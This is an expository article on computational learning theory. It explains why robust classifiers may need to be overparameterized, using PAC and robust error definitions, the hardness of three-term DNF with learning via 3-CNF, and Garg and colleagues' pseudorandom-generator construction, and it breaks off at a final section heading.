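# Overparameterization as a computational aid in robust learning

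## Robust classifiers, hypothesis classes, and proper and improper learning

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" to a medical scan. Machine learning builds classifiers from labelled examples, but many that do well on ordinary test data are fragile. An adversary can change their answers by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice, or by sticking a small patch on a traffic sign. The goal of robust learning is to train classifiers that keep the right answer under such changes.

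Robust classifiers in practice tend to be large. Small neural networks usually reach lower robust accuracy than big ones, even where the small ones look expressive enough for the task, an observation that Garg, Jha and colleagues (2022), in *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints*, set out to explain. Suppose, then, that a small robust classifier exists. Why might a learner return a large one? One possible answer is that the small classifier is too hard to find. A learner with limited computing time may fail to locate it and still manage to find a bigger classifier that does the same job. Overparameterization, in this sense, means outputting a model with more parameters than the smallest model that does the job. (Much of the deep learning literature uses the word for a different comparison, more parameters than training examples.)

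### Learning from examples

The standard mathematical setting is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. An unknown distribution D generates pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label, 0 or 1. The learner receives m independent pairs from D and returns a classifier h. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh pair from D. Because any learner can receive an unrepresentative sample, PAC learning requires the error to be at most ε only with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample. The learner's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to meet this guarantee for every distribution D, given ε and δ.

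No learner can guarantee this for every possible labelling rule, so the theory measures the learner against a fixed set of classifiers. Most papers call any such set a hypothesis class, but there are two different sets to distinguish. The target class is assumed to contain a good classifier and serves as the benchmark. The output class is the set of classifiers that the learner may return.

A proper learner must return a classifier from the target class, while an improper learner may return any classifier. For example, if the target class consists of single intervals on a line, a learner that sometimes returns a union of two intervals is improper. The learner must still do about as well as the best single interval.

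In the realizable setting, some member of the target class makes no errors, and the learner must achieve error at most ε. The agnostic setting drops that assumption and requires the learner's error to be within ε of the best member's.

### Robust error

To bring in the adversary, the theory adds a perturbation set U(x) for each input x: all the altered versions of x that the adversary may present. For images a common choice is every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, lets U(x) be any non-empty set. The robust error of a classifier h is then

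Pr[some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y],

where the probability is over a fresh pair (x, y) from D. The altered input z keeps the label y of the original, and a single bad z anywhere in U(x) is enough to count the whole example as wrong. When U(x) contains only x, robust error is ordinary error. In the robust versions of the two settings, realizable means that some member of the target class has zero robust error, and agnostic means that nobody assumes this.

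Suppose five points lie on a line at 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, each with probability 1/5. The first three have label 0 and the last two have label 1. The target class consists of thresholds. The classifier with threshold t gives label 1 to every input at or above t and label 0 to the rest. Any t above 3 and up to 6 labels all five points correctly. If the adversary can move each point by up to 1, U(x) is the interval from x − 1 to x + 1. The threshold 3.5 still has zero ordinary error, but its robust error is 1/5 because the adversary can push the point at 3 up to 4, which the classifier labels 1. The threshold 5.5 also has robust error 1/5, because the adversary can push the point at 6 down to 5, which the classifier labels 0. Only thresholds above 4 and up to 5 have zero robust error.

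With a radius of 2, the problem is no longer realizable. The input 4.5 is within distance 2 of both 3 and 6, which have opposite labels, so no classifier, however large, can be robust at both points. The best robust error is 1/5, and the threshold 5.5 attains it.

The natural way to learn a robust classifier is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which picks the member of a class with the fewest robust errors on the training examples. With the five points as training data and a radius of 1, RERM returns some threshold above 4 and up to 5. Nobody can carry out RERM exactly for neural networks, so practitioners approximate it with adversarial training, in which the training program searches for a damaging alteration of each example, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the altered versions. This is only an approximation because the search over U(x) may miss the worst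 alteration, and the adjustment of the weights may stop well short of the best network in the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, treat RERM as the formal counterpart of adversarial training.

### How many examples a finite class needs

Suppose the learner picks from a finite class H, and suppose it always finds a member with no robust errors on the training set. Then

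m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples are enough to guarantee robust error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Fix a classifier whose robust error exceeds ε. It gets through m independent examples without a robust error with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| such classifiers, so the probability that any of them gets through is at most |H|·e^(−εm).
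3. This quantity is at most δ as soon as m reaches the bound above.

Textbooks usually prove this for ordinary error, but the same proof works for robust error. It needs only that the examples are independent and that a fixed classifier is either right or wrong on each one. Both still hold when "wrong on x" means mislabeling some z in U(x), even if U(x) is infinite. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proves a version that also covers the agnostic setting. If the best classifier in H has robust error β, RERM reaches robust error β + ε with on the order of ln|H|·(β + ε)/ε² examples, which reduces to ln|H|/ε when β is zero.

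Because the bound grows with the logarithm of the class size, a much larger class needs only modestly more examples. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 100 examples for a class of 1,000 thresholds and 169 for a class of 1,000,000. H in the bound is the class from which the learner chooses, which need not be the target class. Garg and colleagues point out that an efficient learner may choose from a larger set because it can find a suitable member there quickly. The number of extra examples is proportional to the difference between the logarithms of the two class sizes.

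Many classes are infinite, including the class of all thresholds on the real line, and for these ln|H| is useless. The usual replacement is the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but they can never label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0, so their VC dimension is 1. On the five points above, thresholds produce only 6 of the 32 possible labellings, and this restriction allows a learner to generalize from an infinite class. In ordinary learning, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and a proper learner that minimizes training error suffices. Robust error, however, depends on how a classifier behaves throughout U(x), so counting labellings of the training points alone no longer controls it.

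### Model size and running time

Garg and colleagues measure model size in bits. A learner has model size p if it can return at most 2^p different classifiers. A learner that chooses among 1,024 thresholds has model size 10, and one that trains a network with a million 16-bit weights has model size at most 16 million. The measure depends on how many classifiers the learner could return, so a program that returns the same enormous network whatever the data has model size zero.

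The sample bound grows with model size because ln|H| is about 0.69 times p. The bound is a sufficient condition and can be very loose. For the million-weight network at ε = 0.1, it is roughly 110 million examples, but networks often label fresh inputs well after training on far fewer.

The number of examples thus grows in proportion to p, but the time for a naive search grows much faster, because a learner that tries every member of the class in turn makes up to 2^p attempts. This gap between data and time makes a computational explanation of large models possible. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. For a problem of size 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. An information-theoretic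 learner, by contrast, has limited data but unlimited computing time, so it can run the exhaustive search.

Exhaustive search is not always necessary, but it is hard to prove that a problem has no shortcut. The main tool for this is NP-hardness. NP is the family of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and P is the family that it can also solve in polynomial time. A Sudoku, for example, is slow to solve but takes seconds to check (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). An NP-hardness result therefore rules out an efficient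 algorithm only if P ≠ NP.

Hardness is also difficult to prove for learning problems, because NP-hardness concerns the worst possible input, whereas a learner faces random examples from some distribution. Theorists either make a stronger assumption or prove hardness without such an assumption, but only for a restricted kind of algorithm. Garg and colleagues took the first approach and assumed that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Bubeck and colleagues took the second and proved hardness for learners that use statistical averages over the data rather than individual examples, as most of the learning algorithms in common use do.

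Assumptions of this sort can fail, so it is worth checking what each hardness result assumes. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that testing whether certain logical formulas have a solution takes time exponential in the number of variables. If the result holds, every lower bound that rests on the conjecture would lose its justification. There is no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Such a refutation would leave P versus NP open, because a running time can be less than exponential and still exceed every polynomial.

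### Three meanings of "needs a large model"

The claim that robust learning needs a large model can mean three different things, and evidence about one may be irrelevant to the others.

If no small robust model exists for a task, robustness on that task requires a large model, and no amount of data or computing time will reduce the size needed.

Even when a small robust model exists, the training examples may not distinguish it from non-robust models in the same class. By the finite-class bound, if the target class has a model size of p bits and one of its members has zero robust error, then a number of examples proportional to p is enough for robust empirical risk minimization (RERM). This problem therefore arises only when the class is infinite, or at least very large relative to the number of examples.

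Here the small model exists, and the data are sufficient to identify it or something equally good, but every known way of finding the small model takes too long.

In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues gave a similar list of possible reasons why classifiers at the time were not robust: no robust classifier exists, finding one requires too much data, the data suffice but the computation is intractable, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The last possibility complicates experiments on model size, because a small network may fail to become robust in training due to either a real computational barrier or a poor training method.

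These questions have different answers under four views of large robust models. On the computational view, a small robust model exists and the data determine it, but an efficient learner must choose from a larger output class to succeed. On the representational view, no small model is robust on the task, so even a learner with unlimited time must return a large one. On the statistical view, the target class contains a robust classifier, but a proper learner can fail to find it however many examples it sees, as Montasser showed for a class of VC dimension 1. On the pessimistic view, some robust tasks need only modest data, but no efficient learner can solve them, whatever output class it uses.

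## How a larger class can make the search easy: three-term formulas

The computational view supposes that a learner can sometimes find a good classifier faster in a large class than in a small one, even though the large class has more candidates to try. Learning theorists have known simple examples of this since the 1980s. The standard one comes from *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988), which calls a target class F learnable by an output class G if an efficient learner can return a member of G with small error whenever a member of F produced the labels. Enlarging G can only make the task easier, because any learner that worked before still works, whereas enlarging F makes it harder by allowing more labelling rules. The paper concerns ordinary error, but the method also works against an adversary who flips bits.

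The inputs are strings of n bits, x1 to xn, each of which records whether some feature is present. A literal is a variable or its negation: x3 is true when the third bit is 1, and NOT x3 is true when it is 0. A term is an AND of literals. A three-term DNF (for "disjunctive normal form") is an OR of three terms, for example

(x2 AND x3) OR (x1 AND x3 AND x4) OR (x1 AND x2 AND x4).

The formula gives an input label 1 if at least one term is true. Each of the n variables can appear in a term as it stands, negated or not at all, so there are at most 27^n three-term formulas. With 20 variables that is about 4 × 10^28 formulas, or a model size of about 95 bits. By the finite-class bound, little data is therefore enough, and the difficulty lies in the search.

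### Why the small class is hard to search

A proper learner must return a three-term formula. Pitt and Valiant proved that no efficient learner can do this for every distribution unless RP = NP. RP contains the yes-or-no problems that can be solved by an efficient randomized algorithm that may sometimes wrongly answer "no" but never wrongly answers "yes". Most researchers believe that RP ≠ NP, a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

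The proof turns a colouring puzzle into a learning problem. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined in pairs by edges. It is 3-colourable if each vertex can have one of three colours without any edge joining two vertices of the same colour. Deciding whether an arbitrary graph is 3-colourable is NP-hard. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the simplest version of the translation. Every vertex becomes a positive example (label 1) with a 0 in that vertex's position and 1s elsewhere. Every edge becomes a negative example (label 0) with 0s in the positions of its two ends. A graph with four vertices and the edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4 produces this training set:

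| Part of the graph | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | 0111 | 1 |
| Vertex 2 | 1011 | 1 |
| Vertex 3 | 1101 | 1 |
| Vertex 4 | 1110 | 1 |
| Edge 1–2 | 0011 | 0 |
| Edge 1–3 | 0101 | 0 |
| Edge 2–3 | 1001 | 0 |
| Edge 3–4 | 1100 | 0 |

A three-term formula fits such a table exactly when the graph is 3-colourable.

Suppose first that the graph has a valid colouring. For each colour, form the AND of all variables whose vertices do not have that colour. If vertices 1 and 4 are red, vertex 2 is green and vertex 3 is blue, the red term is (x2 AND x3), and the three terms make the formula displayed above. A vertex's positive example satisfies the term of that vertex's colour, because its only 0 is in the vertex's variable, which the term leaves out. An edge's negative example satisfies no term, because the two ends of the edge have different colours and so every term includes at least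 one of the two variables that are 0.

Conversely, suppose a three-term formula fits the table. Give each vertex the colour of a term that its positive example satisfies. If two neighbours i and j got the same colour, their positive examples would both satisfy the same term T. Then T could not contain xi or xj, since each is 0 in one of the two examples. T also could not contain a negated variable, since every variable is 1 in at least one of them. The negative example for the edge would therefore satisfy T, which contradicts the fit.

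An efficient proper learner would solve the colouring problem. We give it rows drawn uniformly at random from the table and set ε below one divided by the number of rows, so that any formula with error at most ε gets every row right. If the graph is 3-colourable, the learner probably returns a formula that fits. If it is not, no such formula exists, so whatever the learner returns will fail a quick check against the table. Pitt and Valiant used a more general colouring problem, which extends the result to formulas with only two terms. They also pointed out that the proof shows hardness only for particular distributions, so a proper learner might still be fast on natural ones.

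### Rewriting the formula

A clause is an OR of literals, and a 3-CNF (for "conjunctive normal form") is an AND of clauses with at most three literals each. Pitt and Valiant, who credit the observation to R. Boppana, noted that every three-term DNF is equivalent to some 3-CNF. This 3-CNF has one clause for each way of choosing one literal from each of the three terms, and the clause is the OR of the chosen literals.

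Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a two-line proof. If one of the terms is true, all its literals are true, and every clause contains one of them. If all three terms are false, each has a false literal, and the clause made of those three literals is false. For the formula above the recipe produces 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 clauses, which simplify to

(x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR x3) AND (x2 OR x3) AND (x2 OR x4) AND (x3 OR x4).

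The rewriting removes the obstacle because a 3-CNF can fit the data even when the graph has no 3-colouring and so no three-term formula fits. For any graph, the AND of the clauses (xi OR xj), one for each edge, fits the data. Every positive example has a single 0, so it makes all these clauses true, and every negative example makes its own edge's clause false.

### Learning by deletion

A method that goes back to Valiant's 1984 paper makes it easy to find a 3-CNF that fits the data. Servedio first describes the method for a single AND of literals, then extends it to 3-CNFs by treating each clause as a new variable.

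1. Start with the AND of all possible three-literal clauses.
2. For each positive example, delete every clause that the example makes false.
3. Return the AND of the clauses that remain.

The target formula, written as a 3-CNF, labels every positive example 1, so all its clauses are true on those examples and the learner never deletes any of these clauses. Every negative example makes at least one of them false, so the returned formula labels it 0. The returned formula labels every positive example 1 because the learner has deleted every clause that was false on any positive example. The running time is proportional to the number of clauses times the number of examples.

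On four variables there are 32 clauses with three different variables: four ways to choose the variables and eight ways to negate them. Shorter clauses are unnecessary, because (x1 OR x2) is equivalent to (x1 OR x2 OR x3) AND (x1 OR x2 OR NOT x3). In the table above, the first positive example, 0111, makes four clauses false:

- x1 OR NOT x2 OR NOT x3
- x1 OR NOT x2 OR NOT x4
- x1 OR NOT x3 OR NOT x4
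- NOT x2 OR NOT x3 OR NOT x4

Each of the other three positive examples makes four more clauses false. The 16 remaining clauses are those with at most one negated variable. Together they require at least one 1 in every pair of positions, so the returned formula labels an input 1 exactly when it has three or four 1s.

This formula fits all eight rows but differs from the target on one input, 0110, which the target labels 1. If 0110 is at all common, it will turn up in the data as a positive example. The learner will then delete two more clauses and arrive at exactly the target. The deletion method can err only by giving a 0 where the target gives a 1, because the returned formula includes every clause of the target.

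The returned formula is also outside the target class. A three-term formula equivalent to "at least three 1s" would fit the table for the graph in which all four vertices are joined to each other, which is impossible because that graph needs four colours. The learner is fast partly because it doesn't have to convert its answer back into three terms.

### An adversary who flips bits

The method extends to robust learning with one change. Let U(x) contain every string that differs from x in at most r bits, and suppose the problem is realizable, meaning some three-term formula f has zero robust error. In step 2, for each positive example x, the learner deletes every clause that some z in U(x) makes false.

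The learner can decide which clauses to delete without checking every string in U(x). To make a clause with three different variables false, the adversary must flip exactly those of its variables whose literals are true on x. The learner therefore counts the clause's true literals on x and deletes the clause if the count is at most r. With r = 0, this is the original algorithm.

The returned formula h is robustly correct on every training example. Since f has zero robust error, with probability 1 it makes no robust errors on the training set. We can write f as an AND of clauses.

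1. Let x be a positive example and z any string in U(x). Then f(z) = 1, so every clause of f is true on z, and the learner never deletes a clause of f.
2. For a positive example x, every remaining clause is true on all of U(x), so h(z) = 1 for every z in U(x).
3. For a negative example x and any z in U(x), f(z) = 0, so some clause of f is false on z. By step 1 that clause is part of h, so h(z) = 0.

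The algorithm therefore performs exact RERM over the 3-CNFs whenever the problem is realizable, and the finite-class bound limits its robust error on new examples.

For example, let r = 1, let 1111 be a positive example and 0000 a negative one, and let the target be (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4), with one term repeated to make three. The altered versions of 1111 are 1111 itself and the four positive examples in the table above. The learner deletes the same 16 clauses as before and again returns "at least three 1s". Flipping one bit leaves 1111 with three 1s and 0000 with one, so the formula is robust at both.

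With r = 2, the string 1100 is within two flips of both examples, so no classifier can be robust at both and the guarantee no longer applies. More generally, three flips can falsify any clause of three literals, and hence any three-term formula that is not true on every input. So no formula in the target class can be robust to three flips on even one positive example, unless it always gives label 1. With the same exception, formulas with k terms can be robust to at most k − 1 flips on a positive example, and the deletion method then needs clauses of k literals, of which there are up to (2n)^k.

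The proof from graph colouring does not carry over to the robust problem. In a table built from a graph, each negative example is one flip away from two positive examples, so with r = 1 no classifier is robust on every row. The proof leaves open whether a proper learner can quickly find a robust three-term formula.

The deletion method also depends heavily on realizability. A single negative example mislabeled as positive can make the learner delete clauses that the target needs. Agnostic learning is much harder even without an adversary. Servedio reports that an efficient agnostic learner for a single AND of literals would yield an efficient learner for DNFs with many terms, and nobody has found one.

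*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) proved that no non-trivial class is robustly learnable for every distribution if the adversary can flip even one bit. This does not contradict the positive result above, because the paper defines robust error differently. Under its definition, which *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) calls "exact-in-the-ball", the learner's answer on an altered input must match the target's answer on that same altered input. The definition used here keeps the label of the original input. If the distribution generates only the input 1111, for example, no amount of data reveals the target's answer on 0111, so the learner has to guess it under the exact-in-the-ball definition. Under the definition used here, the learner can safely give 0111 the same label as 1111.

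### The price in examples

Zhao describes improper learning as replacing a computational barrier with a need for more data, and the finite-class bound quantifies that need. With n = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 690 examples for a learner that chooses among the 27^20 three-term formulas. For the 3-CNFs, Zhao counts at most (2n)^3 clauses, which is 64,000 here. Each clause is either in the formula or not, so there are at most 2^64,000 formulas, and the bound is about 444,000 examples. The same figures apply to robust error.

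Both numbers are upper bounds, and the second is looser than necessary because the count of 64,000 includes the same clause in several orders and clauses that repeat a variable. Only 9,120 clauses have three different variables, and these are enough to express every 3-CNF. Counting only these lowers the bound to about 63,000, which is still about 90 times the bound for three-term formulas. The gap also widens with n, because the bound grows roughly in proportion to n for three-term formulas and to n³ for 3-CNFs.

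In return, the search takes only seconds on an ordinary computer, because checking 9,120 clauses against 63,000 examples takes under 600 million simple steps. Trying all 4 × 10^28 three-term formulas at a billion a second would take more than a trillion years. Cleverer searches exist, and some may well be fast at 20 variables, but if RP ≠ NP, none of them runs in time polynomial in n.

### Does a fast learner need the larger class?

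If RP and NP differ, an efficient learner for this problem must sometimes return something other than a three-term formula. Pitt and Valiant showed that for k of at least 4, allowing a learner for k-term formulas to use up to 2k − 3 terms does not help. Servedio describes stronger results from 2008 and 2021. The 2008 result shows that for any fixed k, no efficient learner can learn even two-term formulas by returning k-term ones, though it only needs an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/k. The 2021 result extends the hardness to any output that combines k linear threshold functions, which label an input by comparing a weighted sum of its bits with a cut-off. These results do not rule out returning a 3-CNF, because its number of clauses can grow with n.

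Another of Pitt and Valiant's examples, the Boolean threshold function, looks more like a neural network. It gives label 1 when at least a certain number of features from a chosen set are present, so every weight is 0 or 1. Pitt and Valiant proved that proper learning of this class is also hard unless RP = NP. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) points out that the difficulty disappears if the learner may use arbitrary weights. The larger class differs from the target class only in the weights it allows.

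In both examples a larger class is enough to make learning fast, but neither result proves that a fast learner needs a class that large. The hardness proofs rule out particular forms of output, whatever their size in bits. There might be an efficient learner for three-term formulas whose outputs take a different form and need only a few hundred bits at n = 20, compared with 9,120 for the 3-CNFs. According to Servedio, nobody has improved on the n^O(k) running time of Valiant's approach for constant k in four decades, but a learner for k-term formulas that runs in time polynomial in both n and k is still conceivable. A proof that a larger class is necessary has to cover every possible form of output, as Garg and colleagues do for tasks they designed for that purpose.

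## The computational view: tasks where every efficient learner must output a large model

Garg and colleagues designed a task for which a robust classifier with a short description exists, but every efficient learner must output a far larger model, whatever form the model takes. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist.

The construction starts from a labelling rule that takes many bits to store. A pseudorandom generator then gives the rule a short description that no efficient learner can find. A second secret string makes efficient learners need a larger model for robust classification than for ordinary classification.

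### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to invert. Hard to invert means that every efficient algorithm, including randomized ones, has a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to f(x) when given only f(x) for a string x of λ random bits. The chance is negligible if, for every positive integer k, it is below 1/λᵏ once λ is large enough.

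A pseudorandom generator g stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer one. With a seed of λ bits and an output of α bits, g can produce at most 2^λ of the 2^α possible strings. Yet for any efficient algorithm that takes a string and outputs yes or no, the probability of yes must differ only negligibly between outputs of g and truly random strings. An efficient algorithm with a larger difference is called a distinguisher, and it breaks the generator. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of JAX, a machine learning library that generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

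Johan Håstad and three co-authors proved in 1999 that any one-way function can be turned into a generator whose output length is any chosen polynomial in λ, such as λ^5 or λ^10. Conversely, generators yield one-way functions, so one exists if and only if the other does.

Nobody has proved either one. A proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, an efficient algorithm could find the seed behind any output. P ≠ NP alone might not be enough. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes a world, consistent with current knowledge, in which some problems are hard even on typical inputs but one-way functions do not exist. The nearest recent advance concerns VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that theorists have regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports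 that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026.

### A rule that takes many bits to store

The task is defined by a secret string P of α bits (no relation to the complexity class P). Each input x is a random string of α bits, and its label is the inner product ⟨x, P⟩ modulo 2. The label is 0 if the number of positions where x and P both have a 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd. With P = 101011 and x = 110010, both strings have a 1 in positions 1 and 5, so the label is 0.

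P is easy to find because each labelled example gives a linear equation in its bits. The example above gives P1 + P2 + P5 = 0, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, recovers P from slightly more than α examples. Each wrong candidate fits a random example with probability 1/2, so by the argument behind the finite-class bound, the probability that any of them fits all of α + 10 examples is below 2^−10, or about 1 in 1,000.

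However, the rule takes a lot of memory to store. Suppose a model contains all of P except ten bits. It can determine the label only when x has a 0 in all ten missing positions, which happens for one input in 1,024. On every other input, the missing bits decide whether the count is even or odd, so the model can only guess. Overall, it is right 50.05% of the time, so when α = 1,000, even a model that contains 99% of P is practically useless.

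A model could also summarize P in some cleverer way than copying part of it. To cover every possible summary, the proof uses min-entropy to measure how much remains unknown about P. A random string has b bits of min-entropy if the best single guess is correct with probability 2^−b. Before learning, P has α bits of min-entropy. A p-bit model can take at most 2^p values, and each value adds at most 2^−α to the probability of guessing P correctly. Someone with the model can therefore guess P correctly with probability at most 2^(p−α), so on average the model removes at most p bits of min-entropy. For models of α/2 bits, Garg and colleagues show that more than α/4 bits of min-entropy remain, except with probability at most 2^(−α/4).

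The leftover hash lemma, a standard tool in cryptography, connects this uncertainty about P to uncertainty about the label. The special case needed here has a short proof. Suppose P has b bits of min-entropy given the model. For each x, let bias(x) be the probability that the label is 0 minus the probability that it is 1, both given the model.

1. Draw two strings P and P′ independently from the distribution that remains once the model is known. The average of bias(x)² over all x is the fraction of cases in which P and P′ give x the same label, minus the fraction in which they give it different labels.
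2. If P and P′ differ, they agree on exactly half of all inputs, so these cases cancel out. If P = P′, they always agree. The average of bias(x)² is therefore the probability that P = P′, which is at most 2^−b.
3. It follows that the average size of bias(x) is at most 2^(−b/2). The best possible guess at the label is right with probability at most 1/2 + ½·2^(−b/2).

For b = 10, accuracy is at most 51.6%, no matter which ten bits of information about P are missing. For b = 100, the limit exceeds one half by less than 10^−15.

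At this stage computing time makes no difference. Any successful learner needs nearly α bits, and an efficient one can find them.

### A short description that is hard to find

Now let P be the output g(s) of a pseudorandom generator with a random λ-bit seed s. A learner with unlimited computation can compute g(s) for every seed and return a seed whose output fits the data, which is a model of λ bits. An efficient learner can still solve the linear equations and return all α bits of P.

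Suppose that an efficient learner could achieve error below 1/3 with models of at most α/2 bits. It would then provide a way to break the generator:

1. Take a string P that is either an output of g or truly random.
2. Draw random inputs, label them with ⟨x, P⟩ and run the learner on them.
3. Draw one more random input and answer yes if the learner's model labels it correctly.

The procedure answers yes with probability above 2/3 when P is an output of g, by assumption, but with probability very close to 1/2 when P is truly random, by the min-entropy argument. Since the procedure is efficient and distinguishes the two cases, no such learner exists if g is a secure generator.

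A toy generator with a 2-bit seed and a 6-bit output makes the two kinds of learner concrete:

| Seed | P |
|---|---|
| 00 | 110100 |
| 01 | 011010 |
| 10 | 101011 |
| 11 | 000111 |

Suppose the seed is 10 and the training inputs are 110010, 011001 and 000011, all with label 0. The first input rules out seed 11, the second 00 and the third 01, so the unlimited learner returns the two bits 10. Gaussian elimination does not use the table. Its three equations in six unknowns leave 8 of the 64 possible strings, so it needs at least three more examples before it returns six bits.

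The seed-finding learner also works as a distinguisher. Suppose it receives plenty of examples labelled with an unknown string. If the string is in the table, the 2-bit model labels every input correctly. A truly random string is in the table with probability only 4/64. Otherwise it differs from the model's string, and the two strings give the same label on exactly half of all inputs. The average accuracy for random strings is therefore 1/16 + 15/32, or about 53%, compared with 100% for strings from the table.

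With four seeds there is no security to break, since anyone can search the whole table. With λ = 128 the table has about 3.4 × 10^38 rows, and searching it at a billion rows a second would take about 10^22 years. The security assumption is that no shortcut makes the search efficient.

Theorists more often use learners as distinguishers to prove that a task is impossible to learn efficiently. In the standard version, which Goldberg and colleagues present, a pseudorandom function generates the labels. A truly random function labels every input independently, so a feasible number of examples doesn't help predict the labels of new inputs, and the proof rules out efficient learners of every model size. Garg and colleagues instead chose a rule that an efficient learner can learn even when P is truly random. Only learners with small models fail on it, so their proof gives a lower bound on model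 size.

### Adding an adversary

The task as described so far has no robust solution, because the adversary can flip a bit of x where P has a 1 and produce another ordinary input with the opposite label. Garg and colleagues therefore encode the content of the input with an error-correcting code.

Each input now contains two copies of a random message m (a string here, not the number of examples). The first copy is unmasked, and the second is masked as Enc(m) + Q, where Enc(m) is an encoded version of m and Q is a second long secret string. The label is ⟨m, P⟩. Without an adversary, a classifier can read m from the unmasked copy and needs only P. An adversary can overwrite that copy, and the classifier then needs Q to recover m from the masked one.

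The code is a Reed–Solomon code, which uses the k symbols of the message as the coefficients of a polynomial and lists the polynomial's values at n points. Two different polynomials of degree less than k agree at no more than k − 1 points, so a decoder can correct up to (n − k)/2 wrong symbols. With R = k/n, this limit is (1 − R)n/2, which is also the number of symbols the adversary may change in the whole input.

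Take the message (2, 3), with arithmetic modulo 11 for simplicity. It stands for the line 2 + 3t, whose values at t = 1 to 8 form the codeword:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enc(m) | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Q | 7 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Enc(m) + Q | 1 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Here k = 2 and n = 8, so the adversary may change three symbols. It needs two changes to overwrite the clear message and can use the third to alter one masked symbol. A classifier that has Q subtracts it from the masked row and finds that seven of the eight points lie on the line 2 + 3t, which recovers the message. Without any knowledge of Q, the masked row carries no information about the message, because every message is consistent with it for some Q.

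A model might contain part of Q, though. In the example, two symbols of Q would be enough to unmask two points and draw the line through them. To prevent this, the attack in the proof adds random errors in random places of the masked copy. It first uses Rn changes on the clear message, which leaves (1 − 3R)n/2 for the errors. The construction requires R < 1/3 so that this number is positive.

The proof must then show that Enc(m) + Q with these errors looks random to anyone who has only a small model. Garg and colleagues consider linear tests, which add up chosen multiples of the symbols and check the sum for a pattern. On any set of at most Rn symbols, a random codeword is already perfectly uniform. A test on more symbols detects no pattern if at least one random error falls among them, and the probability that none does is at most (1 − R)^((1−3R)n/2). Given this resistance to linear tests,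 adding a string Q with nearly full min-entropy makes the result almost perfectly random.

The "nearly full" condition is demanding because the errors compensate for only a fixed number of lost bits per symbol of Q, and each symbol has on the order of log λ bits. The argument therefore works only for models whose size is at most a small multiple of β/log λ, where β is the length of Q in bits.

As with P, the final step replaces a random Q with the output of a generator that has a λ-bit seed. A distinguisher can create training data from a candidate Q, run the learner, attack a fresh input and check the answer. It can run the attack itself because the attack is fast and does not depend on the learner's model. The lower bound therefore holds even for efficient attackers, although limiting the attacker's computing power reduces the model size in another of the paper's tasks.

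### Keeping the inputs short

So far the inputs are as long as the secret strings, so large models would be unsurprising. Garg and colleagues shorten the inputs with a sampler, a tool from Salil Vadhan's work on cryptography. A sampler turns a short random string u into a list of positions in a much longer string. The label then depends only on the bits of P at those positions.

The model must still contain nearly all of P, because each new input selects different positions. Suppose a model contains half of P and an input selects 200 positions. About 100 of the selected bits will be missing, and the model can only guess the label at random unless the message has a 0 at every missing position. Vadhan's result extends this to arbitrary summaries of P by showing that, apart from a tiny error, the selected bits have almost as much min-entropy per bit as the whole string.

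The finished input has four parts:

- a string u1, which selects positions in P
- a string u2, which selects positions in Q
- the message m in the clear
- Enc(m) plus the selected part of Q

Error-correcting codes protect u1 and u2, so the adversary cannot change the selection. The input has on the order of n·log λ bits. Garg and colleagues give the example n = λ^0.1, α = λ^5 and β = λ^10, where the inputs are far smaller than the models.

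### What the theorems establish

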